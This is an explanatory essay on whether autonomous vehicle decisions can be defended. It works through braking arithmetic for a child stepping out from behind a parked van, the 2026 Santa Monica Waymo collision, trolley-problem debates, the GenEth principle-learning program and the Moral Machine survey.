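# Can autonomous vehicle decisions be defended, and can finite rules cover every driving situation?

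## What does it mean for an autonomous vehicle's decision to be defensible?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a road vehicle that can drive itself without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a taxi service with AVs in several American cities. Its vehicles had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Hardly any of that driving needs defending, but occasionally an AV brakes too late or passes somebody too fast, and a person gets hurt. Its makers then have to explain why the vehicle did what it did and whether it should have.

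It isn't obvious what would count as a good defense of an autonomous vehicle's decision. Engineers can write down only a finite number of rules, principles and example cases, but new traffic situations never stop arising. Sooner or later a vehicle will act in a situation nobody anticipated, and its makers will have to defend that decision too.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do the whole job of driving within a particular operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions the system is designed for, including places, roads, weather and times of day. A scenario is a sequence or combination of situations used to assess whether the ADS is safe. A maker can exclude fog or motorways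 from the ODD, but if the ODD includes residential streets, the vehicle may encounter children there.

### How an AV plans

An AV drives by repeating one cycle many times a second. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a current version. Software combines the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the surroundings. It then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each point. The AV follows the trajectory that the software rates best until the next cycle replaces it.

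*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of planning. Route planning finds a route to the destination and can ignore other traffic. Behaviour planning determines whether to follow, change lanes or yield. Trajectory planning determines how the vehicle will move over the next few seconds.

Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, built a planner in which the choice among trajectories is easy to see. They reduced recordings of human driving to 1,024 path shapes and 256 speed profiles. Any path can go with any profile, which gives 262,144 candidates. A neural network scores paths and profiles separately, discards the weak ones, and scores the surviving combinations in detail. The planner then picks

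τ* = arg max s(τ, o)

or, in words, the trajectory τ with the highest score s, given the sensor observations o. The score may reflect closeness to what human drivers did, safety, or compliance with traffic rules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, passenger comfort, energy use and the estimated risk of collision among the things that path planners weigh, so comfort and collisions can end up on one scale.

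Because nobody knows what the traffic will do next, some planners test each candidate trajectory against several possible futures. *CoPlanner* (2025) scores each candidate over eight seconds in several generated futures and averages the results. If no candidate's opening stretch passes a basic check, the planner orders emergency braking for that cycle. If a child runs into the road in one future out of twenty, averaging gives that future a twentieth of the weight, so a fast trajectory that does well in the other nineteen may still win. An engineer could instead have rejected any candidate that does badly in its worst future. Averaging is therefore a design choice, and the people who made it can be asked to explain it.

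Sun and colleagues' planner is an end-to-end model, a neural network that learns to turn sensor data into driving actions with few or no hand-written rules. Waymo's engineers consider the pure form of this design too opaque to trust. Waymo reports that it puts a separate validation layer behind its own networks to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

### A child behind a parked van

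An AV is travelling at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h, or 29 mph) on a two-way street with a solid centre line. As it passes a parked van, a child steps out 12 m ahead. A cyclist is coming the other way.

The ADS needs 0.2 s to detect the child and apply the brakes, which then slow the vehicle by 8 m/s every second. The AV covers 13 × 0.2 = 2.6 m during the delay and needs another 13² / (2 × 8) = 10.6 m to stop. That makes 13.2 m, but only 12 m are available, which leaves 9.4 m for braking. The AV therefore hits the child at √(13² − 2 × 8 × 9.4), or about 4.3 m/s, after braking has removed nearly nine tenths of its kinetic energy. Swerving across the centre line might spare the child but would endanger the cyclist. In *Enter Technico*, an article on AV policy from an engineering standpoint, Hölzer (2025) argues that braking should be the default in crashes and evasive action the exception.

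If the AV passes the van at 10 m/s, it stops in 8.3 m and endangers neither the child nor the cyclist. The same arithmetic gives the following results for other speeds and for a child who appears closer.

| Speed past the van | Distance needed to stop | Child appears at 12 m | Child appears at 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | 13.2 m | hit at 4.3 m/s | hit at 9.1 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 11.4 m | stops in time | hit at 7.4 m/s |
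| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | stops in time | hit at 2.0 m/s |
| 8 m/s | 5.6 m | stops in time | stops in time |

The AV's choice of speed, made a few seconds before anyone was in danger, matters more here than anything it does once the child is visible. Driving 50 m at 10 m/s instead of 13 m/s adds only a little over a second to the trip. An observer who considers only what happens after the child appears sees a hard dilemma between a child and a cyclist, and misses that the earlier choice of speed created it.

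*The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) argues that autonomous vehicles make sequences of decisions while knowing only part of their surroundings, so a single choice between known outcomes represents their decisions poorly. Roff prefers a mathematical model in which the vehicle assigns a probability to whatever it can't see, such as a pedestrian behind a van, and considers later consequences when choosing actions. The European Commission similarly requires by law anticipatory behaviour where a critical situation could become imminent, for example when pedestrians are hidden from view.

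None of this shows that 10 m/s is the right speed. The AV would still hit a child who appears 8 m ahead, though at a low impact speed, and preventing every such collision would require AVs to crawl past every parked car in the city. Some risk has to remain, and physics doesn't determine how much is acceptable.

### Who wants an answer

A case similar to the example occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo AV was driving at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school. A nine-year-old got out of the last car and hurried into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The AV braked, hit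 her, and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo's public defence concerned the braking. According to the company's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the AV slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation by the vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), instead concerns whether the AV showed "appropriate caution" beforehand, given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

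Even if Waymo is entirely right about the braking, its car may have been going too fast. Waymo compares the car with a human driver in the same situation, which presumably means one already doing 17 mph (7.6 m/s), so the comparison doesn't show whether that speed was sensible. The parked-van example doesn't settle the question either, because it suggests 10 m/s as a safe speed, and even 7.6 m/s may be too fast outside a school at drop-off time.

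People who ask whether a vehicle's decision was defensible want different things. The NTSB is looking for a probable cause so that it can recommend ways to prevent future crashes. NHTSA has to consider an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same automated driving system. A court hearing a damages claim would typically ask whether the company fell short of a legal standard. The public has to decide, roughly, whether it wants these vehicles on its streets, and Waymo's reported reduction of more than tenfold in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers matters a good deal to that decision.

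The same figure is close to useless to the parents of an injured child, who can accept it and still ask why the vehicle was going that fast past their daughter. Hölzer adds that fewer crashes overall may hide a shift of risk from the people inside vehicles to the people outside them, and citing the total doesn't answer a complaint about that shift. He is also wary of treating public approval as the test, because the judgments that surveys record may lack good grounds.

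### Explaining, justifying, excusing

Suppose the log from the parked-van crash shows that the ADS estimated a one in ten thousand chance of a pedestrian behind the van, chose a speed of 13 m/s, detected the child at 12 m and braked 0.2 s later. This causal explanation could be complete and still give the maker no defence.

A justification is the claim that 13 m/s was the right speed, given what the ADS could know. Someone offering an excuse concedes that the speed was wrong but argues for less blame, for example because a supplier had shipped a faulty sensor and no reasonable inspection would have found the fault.

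Excuses that work for human drivers often fail for AVs. A driver who panics gets some sympathy because nobody reasons well in one second, but the people who programmed the AV had months. Roff quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin, who says designers bear more responsibility when things go badly because they have time to get it right. Roff herself thinks it absurd to place a moral obligation on the vehicle, but sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives. The engineers had months to think about children and vans in general, but if something happens that they had no reason to imagine, "nobody could have known" becomes a serious excuse again, and the dispute is then about what they should have imagined.

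Because the makers have months to decide, they are also defending a policy, not only an act. They can defend a policy in advance, using only probabilities, across all the parked vans the fleet will ever pass. Cars that pass at 10 m/s will occasionally injure a child, and cars that pass at 13 m/s will nearly always do so without incident, so a single outcome is weak evidence for or against either policy.

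But a good policy doesn't automatically justify every act under it. If the cameras had detected a ball rolling out from behind the van, and the AV had held 10 m/s anyway because its policy set that speed for vans, the maker would have to defend the AV's decision given the evidence it had at the time, including the ball.

### The moral design problem

The underlying question is which values an AV's decision-making algorithm ought to reflect, which the philosopher Geoff Keeling calls the "moral design problem" in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Some writers approach it through crashes in which harm to someone is unavoidable, including the invented two-option dilemmas known as trolley cases. Others start from ordinary driving, such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian may or may not step out. The parked van example involves both kinds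 of situation, a few seconds apart.

Keeling sets out the standard model for choices under risk. A decision-maker lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability and each outcome a value, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted sum. For the van, let p be the probability that a child steps out at a distance where slowing down makes a difference, H the harm that slowing would then avoid, and c the loss from a second's delay. Under this model, slowing down is better when pH > c. Data from past driving can help estimate p, but they can't supply the ratio of H to c. They also can't show that adding up is the right method, given that the passenger gains the second and the child bears the risk.

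Perhaps very little of this has to happen inside the vehicle. Keeling borrows a distinction from utilitarian ethics between a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, and a decision procedure, which is how an agent chooses. A utilitarian can believe that right actions are those that do the most good and also that people do more good by practising gratitude and kindness than by calculating consequences. Similarly, the criterion for an AV might be that it imposes no risk on others that its makers couldn't justify to them, while its decision procedure might be a speed cap beside parked vans or a trained network with no explicit rules.

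Keeling wants philosophers to work on the criterion and then work with engineers and others on the design. He is sceptical of philosophers who write crash algorithms, partly because those algorithms need facts that an AV may not have, such as how many people are in the way.

This helps with neural networks, since nobody has to find a moral principle among the weights. But a company that cites an admirable criterion must still show that the vehicle's decision procedure produces actions that meet it. That factual claim needs the kind of evidence that companies now assemble in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

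### From one choice to all the others

In the earlier example, the AV brakes in its lane and hits the child at 4.3 m/s. The maker says it didn't swerve because an AV shouldn't shift a danger onto someone who had no part in it, in this case the cyclist. That sounds reasonable, but it is a general principle, so it also applies in other situations. The cyclist might be 60 m away and at worst have to brake. The oncoming vehicle might be a heavy lorry whose driver would be unhurt, or the child might be 4 m ahead, where braking will barely help. If the principle forbids swerving in all these cases, many people will doubt it, and their doubt also counts against the original defence.

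The maker can add exceptions to the principle, but if every awkward case gets its own exception, the principle becomes a list of verdicts that gives no reason for deciding the next case. A defence therefore needs something general, and anything general also applies to cases that nobody has considered. This is how the problem of defending a choice leads to the problem of covering every situation.

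Makers can narrow the range of cases by restricting the operational design domain (ODD), and they can list the vehicle's options, as Sun and colleagues did. But even a list of options is only an approximation. When they tested an earlier planner with lists of 1,024 to 16,384 trajectories, its score on a driving benchmark rose with every doubling, from 85.0 to 87.4. At the next doubling, the computer ran out of memory.

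Driving situations can't be listed, because the position of a van, the height of a child, the grip of the road and the path of a cyclist all vary continuously and combine. Waymo, despite its many miles of driving, says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. The reason a manufacturer gives for how its AV passed a child behind a van must therefore also hold for situations no engineer put in a scenario, such as a wheelchair user behind a builder's skip.

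## Do invented crash dilemmas tell us anything about real driving?

Moral philosophers often look for general reasons by inventing cases simple enough that they can change one detail at a time. For AVs these have mostly been trolley cases, and since about 2015 philosophers have argued over whether vehicle designers can learn from them. Keeling, who thinks they can, sets four conditions for such a case. The AV must take one of two actions, it can predict the outcome of each with certainty, each distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither satisfies everyone's interests.

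Keeling starts from two cases that he credits to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In Trolley Driver, a trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. In Transplant, a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people accept steering the trolley and reject killing the patient, although in both cases one person dies instead of five. Foot argues that the driver kills somebody either way, and killing one is less bad than killing five. The surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die, and on Foot's account the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to give aid.

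The best-known driving version is the tunnel problem, which the philosopher Jason Millar published in 2014. An AV is approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out, trips and blocks the lane. The AV can either hit the child or swerve into the rock beside the entrance and kill its passenger.

Foot presents a pair of cases, while Millar presents only one. The difference matters because the "trolley problem" is, strictly, the task of explaining why similar cases get different verdicts. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points out that writers on AVs tend to drop the comparison and collect verdicts on single cases, as the Moral Machine survey did with millions of people. Much of what follows criticises that practice and defends comparing cases.

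### Would an AV ever face one?

Rare things happen over enough miles, and the AV will do something when they do, so Himmelreich doesn't object to trolley cases on the grounds that they are rare. Hübner and White likewise argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) that even if nobody writes a rule for unavoidable crashes, the general control software will determine how the vehicle crashes.

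Himmelreich objects that a trolley case needs both an unavoidable crash and a vehicle with enough control to choose its victim, and each tends to rule out the other. If a fault makes the crash unavoidable, it has probably damaged the AV's ability to choose as well. If the AV is working and somebody steps out in front of it, the outcome depends on its speed. At low speed it may have time to choose, but hitting a wall would only injure the passenger, while hitting the pedestrian might kill them, so the harms are unequal. At a speed that would surely kill the passenger, there is probably no time to choose. Davnall (2019) goes further in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, arguing from vehicle dynamics that the best response to every such hypothetical is the best emergency stop the car can perform.

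The parked-van example supports both of them, up to a point. Suppose the AV's tyres can accelerate it sideways as hard as they can brake it, at 8 m/s², but can't do both at full strength at once. Moving 2 m sideways then takes √(2 × 2 / 8), or 0.71 s. At 13 m/s, and with the 0.2 s delay, the AV travels 11.8 m in that time, and it needs 13.2 m to stop. So it has to choose between hitting the child and steering round only if the child appears between 11.8 m and 13.2 m ahead. Braking is clearly better anywhere in that band, because it reduces the impact speed to 4.7 m/s or less, while swerving sends the AV into the cyclist's lane at 13 m/s.

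The argument is weaker on faster roads. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) the AV needs 44 m to stop but only about 23 m to move 2 m sideways, so there is a band of about 21 m in which it can't stop in time but can still steer away. If Millar's child falls 30 m ahead, full braking leads to an impact at 15 m/s, while a swerve sends the passenger into the rock at closer to 25 m/s. Real swerves are slower and less stable than this calculation assumes, so the band is narrower, but it probably doesn't disappear. Braking may well be right here too, since it removes nearly two thirds of the vehicle's energy and the child might get out of the way. But it also leaves the remaining danger with the child, which vehicle dynamics can't justify.

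Keeling cites an example from Noah Goodall, an early writer on AV ethics, in which a bus swerves into the AV's lane on a two-lane bridge. But his main reply is that even if trolley cases never happen, that doesn't make them irrelevant. He compares them to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, yet the law describes fairly well how pressure and volume vary in real gases. Similarly, a trolley case leaves out everything except the property under study, so that philosophers can see how it affects whether an act is permissible.

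Keeling uses this against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, whose *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* dismisses such cases as too contrived to inform engineering or policy. They had written that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, the motorcyclist will kill several pedestrians. If it accelerates into him, he dies but the crowd is safe. Anyone who thinks that only harm matters has to accept that the AV must kill the motorcyclist, and few people will. So something else matters, plausibly the difference between killing and letting die. Keeling's objection treats the "main" goal as the only one, which it needn't be. The counterexample still works against a proposal to minimise total harm and nothing else.

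The gas analogy is weaker than the counterexample. Physicists can measure real gases, so they know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and near condensation, but nobody can measure how far a verdict on an ideal case departs from the right verdict on a messy one. Keeling only says it is a "not unreasonable hope" that verdicts carry over, which seems about right.

### Adding risk

Nyholm and Smids (2016) argue in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that real crashes pose a different kind of moral problem from trolley cases because their outcomes are uncertain. In their example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for an AV carrying five people. The AV can apparently save them only by swerving onto the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian, but it can't predict either outcome with certainty. It can't measure the truck's load. The truck driver may brake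 or steer back, the road may be slippery, the passengers may not be wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump aside. Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian would accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him, a judgement about risk that trolley cases never require.

*Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that people's choices in these dilemmas depend critically on the risk of injury to each party, which most earlier experiments had left out.

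Keeling answers with the probability-weighted sum from the standard model of choice under risk, which in symbols is

Σ cr(ωᵢ) u(xᵢ)

with cr(ωᵢ) for the probability the AV gives to each way the world might be, and u(xᵢ) for the moral value of the outcome there. Risk enters through cr. Trolley cases bear only on u, the utility function, by showing which properties it should track. An outcome can include how it came about, so u can rate a death by killing as worse than a death the AV merely allowed. And until somebody has settled what u measures, there is no point in computing its expected value.

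This works quite well for the truck case. Suppose the five passengers will certainly die if the AV stays in its lane and survive if it swerves. Let the pedestrian's death count as k passenger deaths, and let p be the chance that swerving kills him. The expected loss, in passenger deaths, is 5 if the AV stays and pk if it swerves. Anyone who rejects the swerve when p = 1 must hold that k > 5, and anyone who accepts it when p = 0.01 must hold that k < 500. Any k between 5 and 500 satisfies both, so a single utility function fits the two judgements that Nyholm and Smids present as belonging to different kinds of reasoning.

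But the trolley verdict established only that k is more than 5, and whether a 10 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian is acceptable depends on whether k is above or below 50. A carmaker's safety engineer needs the value of k, or at least a much narrower range.

Some properties, such as exposure to risk, also can't appear in a trolley case. Nyholm and Smids note that exposing someone to a risk may be wrong even if nothing happens to them. An AV that passes a hundred parked vans at 13 m/s and meets no child has still exposed people to danger to save a second each time. Keeling's definition of an outcome is broad enough to include that exposure, but he couldn't discover its importance from cases in which every result is certain, because nobody in them is merely at risk.

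### Adding responsibility

Trolley cases also leave out fault. The five workmen and the one workman are equally innocent, and philosophy teachers tell students to ignore who might go to prison. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, writing separately, both think fault matters in real crashes. If one party created the danger by driving recklessly, it may be fair for them to bear more of the risk. Kamm's view is telling because she has probably done more than anyone to develop the trolley literature.

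Keeling replies that no set of invented cases could supply the whole answer, and that a factor already shown to matter morally still matters when other factors are added. He writes that letting someone die "is either morally relevant or it is not."

The argument relies too heavily on that sentence. One of the works Keeling cites for the method of idealised cases, Shelly Kagan's 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", criticises the method. Philosophers compare two cases that differ in one factor, see that the verdicts differ, and conclude that the factor makes the same kind of difference everywhere. Kagan objects that this follows only if each factor adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. Factors might instead combine like terms in a product, where one can enlarge another's effect or reduce it to nothing.

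When the motorcyclist is skidding on oil, killing him to protect the crowd seems much worse than letting the crash happen. If he were riding at the crowd on purpose, many people would think it permissible to stop him by force, and the difference between killing and letting die would matter much less. The only change is a second factor, his intention. In the truck example, this means k isn't a constant. It might be well above 5 for a pedestrian walking along the pavement and below 5 for one whose reckless dash across the road made the truck swerve.

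*Morality on the road* (2025) acknowledges at the outset that, even in everyday traffic, it is still unclear which main factors shape moral judgments and how they interact. It surveyed professional philosophers about low-stakes traffic situations, varying the driver's character, obedience to the rules and the outcome.

Foot's distinction shows both the value and the limit of invented cases when applied to the child and the cyclist. The maker defended staying in lane on the ground that an AV shouldn't shift danger onto someone who had no part in it. But the moving AV is the danger to both people, so its position is that of Foot's trolley driver, who does harm either way, and not that of her surgeon. Her cases therefore rule out one argument for the maker's decision, that swerving would kill the cyclist while braking would merely let the child be hurt. The maker needs another argument, perhaps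 that the cyclist was entitled to rely on the centre line, and Foot's cases provide no way of weighing that entitlement against the child's injury.

### Getting an answer into the vehicle

Himmelreich's objection is more practical. In a trolley case, an agent applies a principle to a choice, which suits software built from explicit rules. But engineers increasingly train neural networks, whose choices don't rest on any stated principle. An ethicist could therefore reach a good answer that no engineer knows how to use.

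Keeling concedes much of this objection. Some philosophers have written collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's, for instance, picks the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. Keeling calls the objection "decisive" against such algorithms, which need facts the AV may lack and a style of programming that engineers don't use. But Keeling thinks dilemmas can still be used to work out a criterion of rightness for the people who design the AV.

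Keeling's example is Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it permits an event that saves a larger number of people even if it also kills someone, but forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving others. It would allow turning a trolley away from five people and towards one, but not pushing a large man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. Keeling offers the principle as something a design team could consider, without defending it.

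A design team could use the motorcyclist dilemma to review its planner. An AV that rams the motorcyclist to deflect him is using him as a means. A planner that scores trajectories by total predicted harm to everyone might select that manoeuvre, while one that penalises only the AV's own collisions wouldn't. Reviewers can check which kind of score the planner uses and search simulations for manoeuvres whose benefit depends on hitting somebody. The objection from learned systems therefore doesn't rule out this modest use, provided that somebody does the review.

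### Moral answers and political ones

Even if philosophers agreed about trolley cases, the public might not. Himmelreich therefore thinks these cases call for the wrong kind of answer. They are about what an individual should do, whereas the rules for AVs bind people who disagree deeply about morality. He says a compromise is needed.

Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. A society could agree on an immoral rule, and the rule's immorality would still be a reason to reject it. He also points out that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments without losing public support. In part of his reply, he takes Himmelreich to be proposing a procedure in which individual preferences uniquely determine the policy. According to Nyholm, Himmelreich meant something looser, closer to John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people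 with different moral outlooks deliberate and each find reasons to accept the same arrangement. Some of Keeling's criticism doesn't apply to that version, but his point about immoral agreements still does.

Nyholm recounts an episode that suggests a company can settle little on its own. At the Paris motor show in 2016, a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Surveys had found that people want this from a car they would buy, but want other people's cars to minimise total harm. After an outcry, von Hugo retracted the statement.

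Himmelreich is right that a philosopher's verdict wouldn't have rescued Mercedes, but invented cases can still help the people negotiating a compromise. A legislator who likes "occupants first" should be asked whether an AV may mount the pavement and endanger a pedestrian to spare its passenger a broken wrist. The answer to this trolley-style case would quickly show whether the legislator accepts the rule as stated.

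### Testing common sense instead

Himmelreich would rather start with ordinary driving, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view. "Slow down" is good advice for a human, but an AV must be told by how much, and that depends on the car behind, the neighbourhood and the time of day. The engineers' choice becomes a policy at every crossing the fleet uses, so a small difference in caution can mean a sizeable difference in injuries. Copying human drivers won't settle how cautious an AV should be. Studies that Himmelreich cites found that drivers' willingness to yield varies with the pedestrian's age and race and with income. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes training AVs, especially those using end-to-end models that learn by imitation, to behave as if they had a virtuous driver's practical judgement, but somebody would first have to decide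 which drivers are virtuous.

In a later paper, *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), De Freitas, Andrea Censi and others propose a replacement for the dilemmas. Driving examiners presume that a person who passes has enough common sense to behave decently in situations the test didn't include. De Freitas and his colleagues argue that AVs don't get this presumption and probably shouldn't. They would keep the dilemmas' purpose, which is to see how a driver handles conflicting considerations, but change the premises so that the conflicts are practical and belong in road-rules testing. According to the trade publication Inside Autonomous Vehicles, they say an AV's behaviour should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable.

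A suitable test would be a van that has stopped in the lane. The AV can wait behind it, perhaps for half an hour, or cross the solid centre line to pass. Nobody need be in danger, but the law, the passenger's time and an oncoming cyclist's comfort are reasons for different choices. Testers can stage the scene on a track and repeat it with the cyclist nearer or further away, or with the van's hazard lights on. They can then measure how large a gap the AV needs before it goes, and see whether it hesitates halfway. This provides evidence about things AVs do every day, which a survey about a tunnel can't. The idea also has support outside philosophy. Krisher (2024), in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver’s test like humans*, reported a leading expert's call for the US government to develop a national driver's test for AVs.

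Low-stakes tests also leave a gap, because an AV could wait behind every stopped van and still drive past parked ones at 13 m/s. How it weighs a minute of a passenger's time against a cyclist's comfort is weak evidence of how it weighs a second of that time against a child's life. Somebody still has to defend the ratio it uses when a life is at risk.

Like the dilemmas, the tests are finite in number. Himmelreich warns that the right choice in one trolley case may be wrong in the next, and that whether a principle extends to a new situation is itself a moral question. The same applies to tests that use a staged van. An examiner who watches a learner for forty minutes can draw on long experience of how people who drive well in the test drive afterwards. Nobody has that experience with a newly trained ADS, so a pass supports its behaviour in other situations only as far as someone can show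 that those situations resemble the test in relevant ways.

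## Can judgements about a few cases be extended to new ones?

A parked van and a builder's skip can both hide a person who is about to step into the road. But a van's door may open and its driver may come back, and neither is true of a skip. Before engineers can decide whether an AV should pass a skip the same way it passes a van, somebody has to decide which of these facts matter. People have tried to do this by reasoning from case to case, by having software extract a principle from a few agreed verdicts, and by fitting a statistical model to millions of votes.

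### Adjusting principles to cases

Casuistry settles a new dilemma by comparing it with earlier ones on which people already agree. Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe it in *GenEth* as a branch of applied ethics that avoids starting from principles. Suppose everyone agrees that an AV should slow down beside the van. A casuist asks whether the skip differs in any way that matters. Someone could still be behind it, and slowing would still delay the passenger by about a second, so the AV should slow down there too. Casuistry has the advantage of not needing a complete moral theory. But the casuist had a reason for treating the blocked view as relevant and the van's doors as irrelevant, and that reason is already a small principle.

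Reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls made famous, uses explicit principles but allows both principles and verdicts to be revised. The maker's principle that an AV shouldn't shift danger onto an uninvolved person looked doubtful once the cyclist was 60 m away. She can restrict the principle to serious dangers, or keep it and accept that the AV mustn't swerve even then. She then tries the result on the lorry and on the child 4 m ahead, and keeps revising until she can accept all her principles and verdicts together, though another careful person might settle on different ones.

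In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 AV experts in something like the first round of this process. Most had worked directly on AV development, and three worked for regulators. In one dilemma, the AV had to hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder fell onto the road, and the AV could either hit it and kill the occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed details to see whether the expert would change their mind.

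Eight experts changed their minds in both dilemmas, eight in only one and 13 in neither. Eleven wavered without committing to a new view, and six avoided the question. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives, ten to the rules of the road and ten to responsibility. One expert would save a thousand people over one person, and saw no strong reason to choose differently with two people against one. Another wanted the AV to always stay between the white lines, because anyone who starts listing exceptions will "soon run out of lists".

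The interviewers improvised their follow-up questions, so these counts can't show which consideration matters most. They do suggest that people who build AVs hold several principles and haven't worked out how to combine them.

### Extracting a principle from six cases

Anderson and Anderson's GenEth is a program that turns ethicists' verdicts into an explicit principle. In their driving example, a human is driving and the question is whether the car should take control. An ethicist gives each option a whole-number score on five duties, in this order: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The program then subtracts the worse option's scores from the better option's.

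In the first case, the driver steers round an object into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so we subtract the first set of scores from the second to get (0, 0, 2, 0, 0). In the sixth case, someone is standing in front of the car and the driver hasn't begun to brake. Taking control is better, so we subtract the scores for leaving the driver alone from those for taking control, which gives (0, 0, −2, 0, 2).

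GenEth begins with a principle so general that it prefers every option to every other. It raises the minimum differences until the principle endorses no wrong verdict, and adds an alternative clause whenever this would exclude a right one. After six cases, one option is preferable to another if its advantage meets at least one of these conditions:

- at least 1 on staying in lane
- at least 1 on preventing collisions
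- at least 1 on preventing imminent harm
- at least 1 on the speed limit, and no worse than −1 on imminent harm
- no worse than −1 on lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm

Engineers can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it and cite those cases in defence of a decision. The program also detects contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist must then add a duty or a finer scale to explain the difference. This process is a form of reflective equilibrium in which the program does some of the record-keeping.

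The ethicist must still score each new case, such as that of the parked van. Suppose a human is driving past it at 13 m/s, within the speed limit, and the car could take over and slow down. Nobody is visible. If the ethicist scores both options 0 on imminent harm, the case has the same scores as steering round an object into a clear lane, and the principle leaves the driver in control. If slowing down has a one-point advantage on harm, the third condition favours slowing and the last favours not slowing, so the options tie. With a two-point advantage, slowing wins. The principle therefore gives an answer only after someone has assigned a whole-number score to the possible harm to a child who may not be there. Anderson and Anderson treat probability as affecting the scores, but leave its calculation to other parts of the system.

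To test GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four fields, including medication reminders and search and rescue. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. But one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and without those answers the figure is 85 per cent. Six of the eight driving questions were cases the program had learned from, so only two tested whether its judgements about driving extend to new cases.

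More than one principle can fit the same six verdicts. Anderson and Anderson report that a decision tree, another standard learning method, was given the same cases and produced a rule that covered fewer new ones. The choice of algorithm therefore affects what the AV does in situations the ethicists never discussed.

### Forty million decisions

One response is to collect far more verdicts. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report on a website that opened in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw sessions of 13 dilemmas in which an AV would kill one of two groups, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

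- humans or pets
- more or fewer lives
- young or old
- men or women
- fit or less fit
- higher or lower social status
- passengers or pedestrians
- legal or illegal crossing
- staying on course or swerving

Because the site varied the details at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor averaged over the others. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young over old. Young characters, for example, were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course were weak.

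Awad and colleagues also sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes Latin America and France. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. In countries with a weaker rule of law, people were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

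In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine's format had produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. They asked eight questions about general policy, such as whether AVs should save children, save elderly people, or treat their lives equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more lives. The Moral Machine team replied that Bigman and Gray had used a different method, asking about policies one factor at a time, while Moral Machine visitors had compared outcomes that differed in many ways at once.

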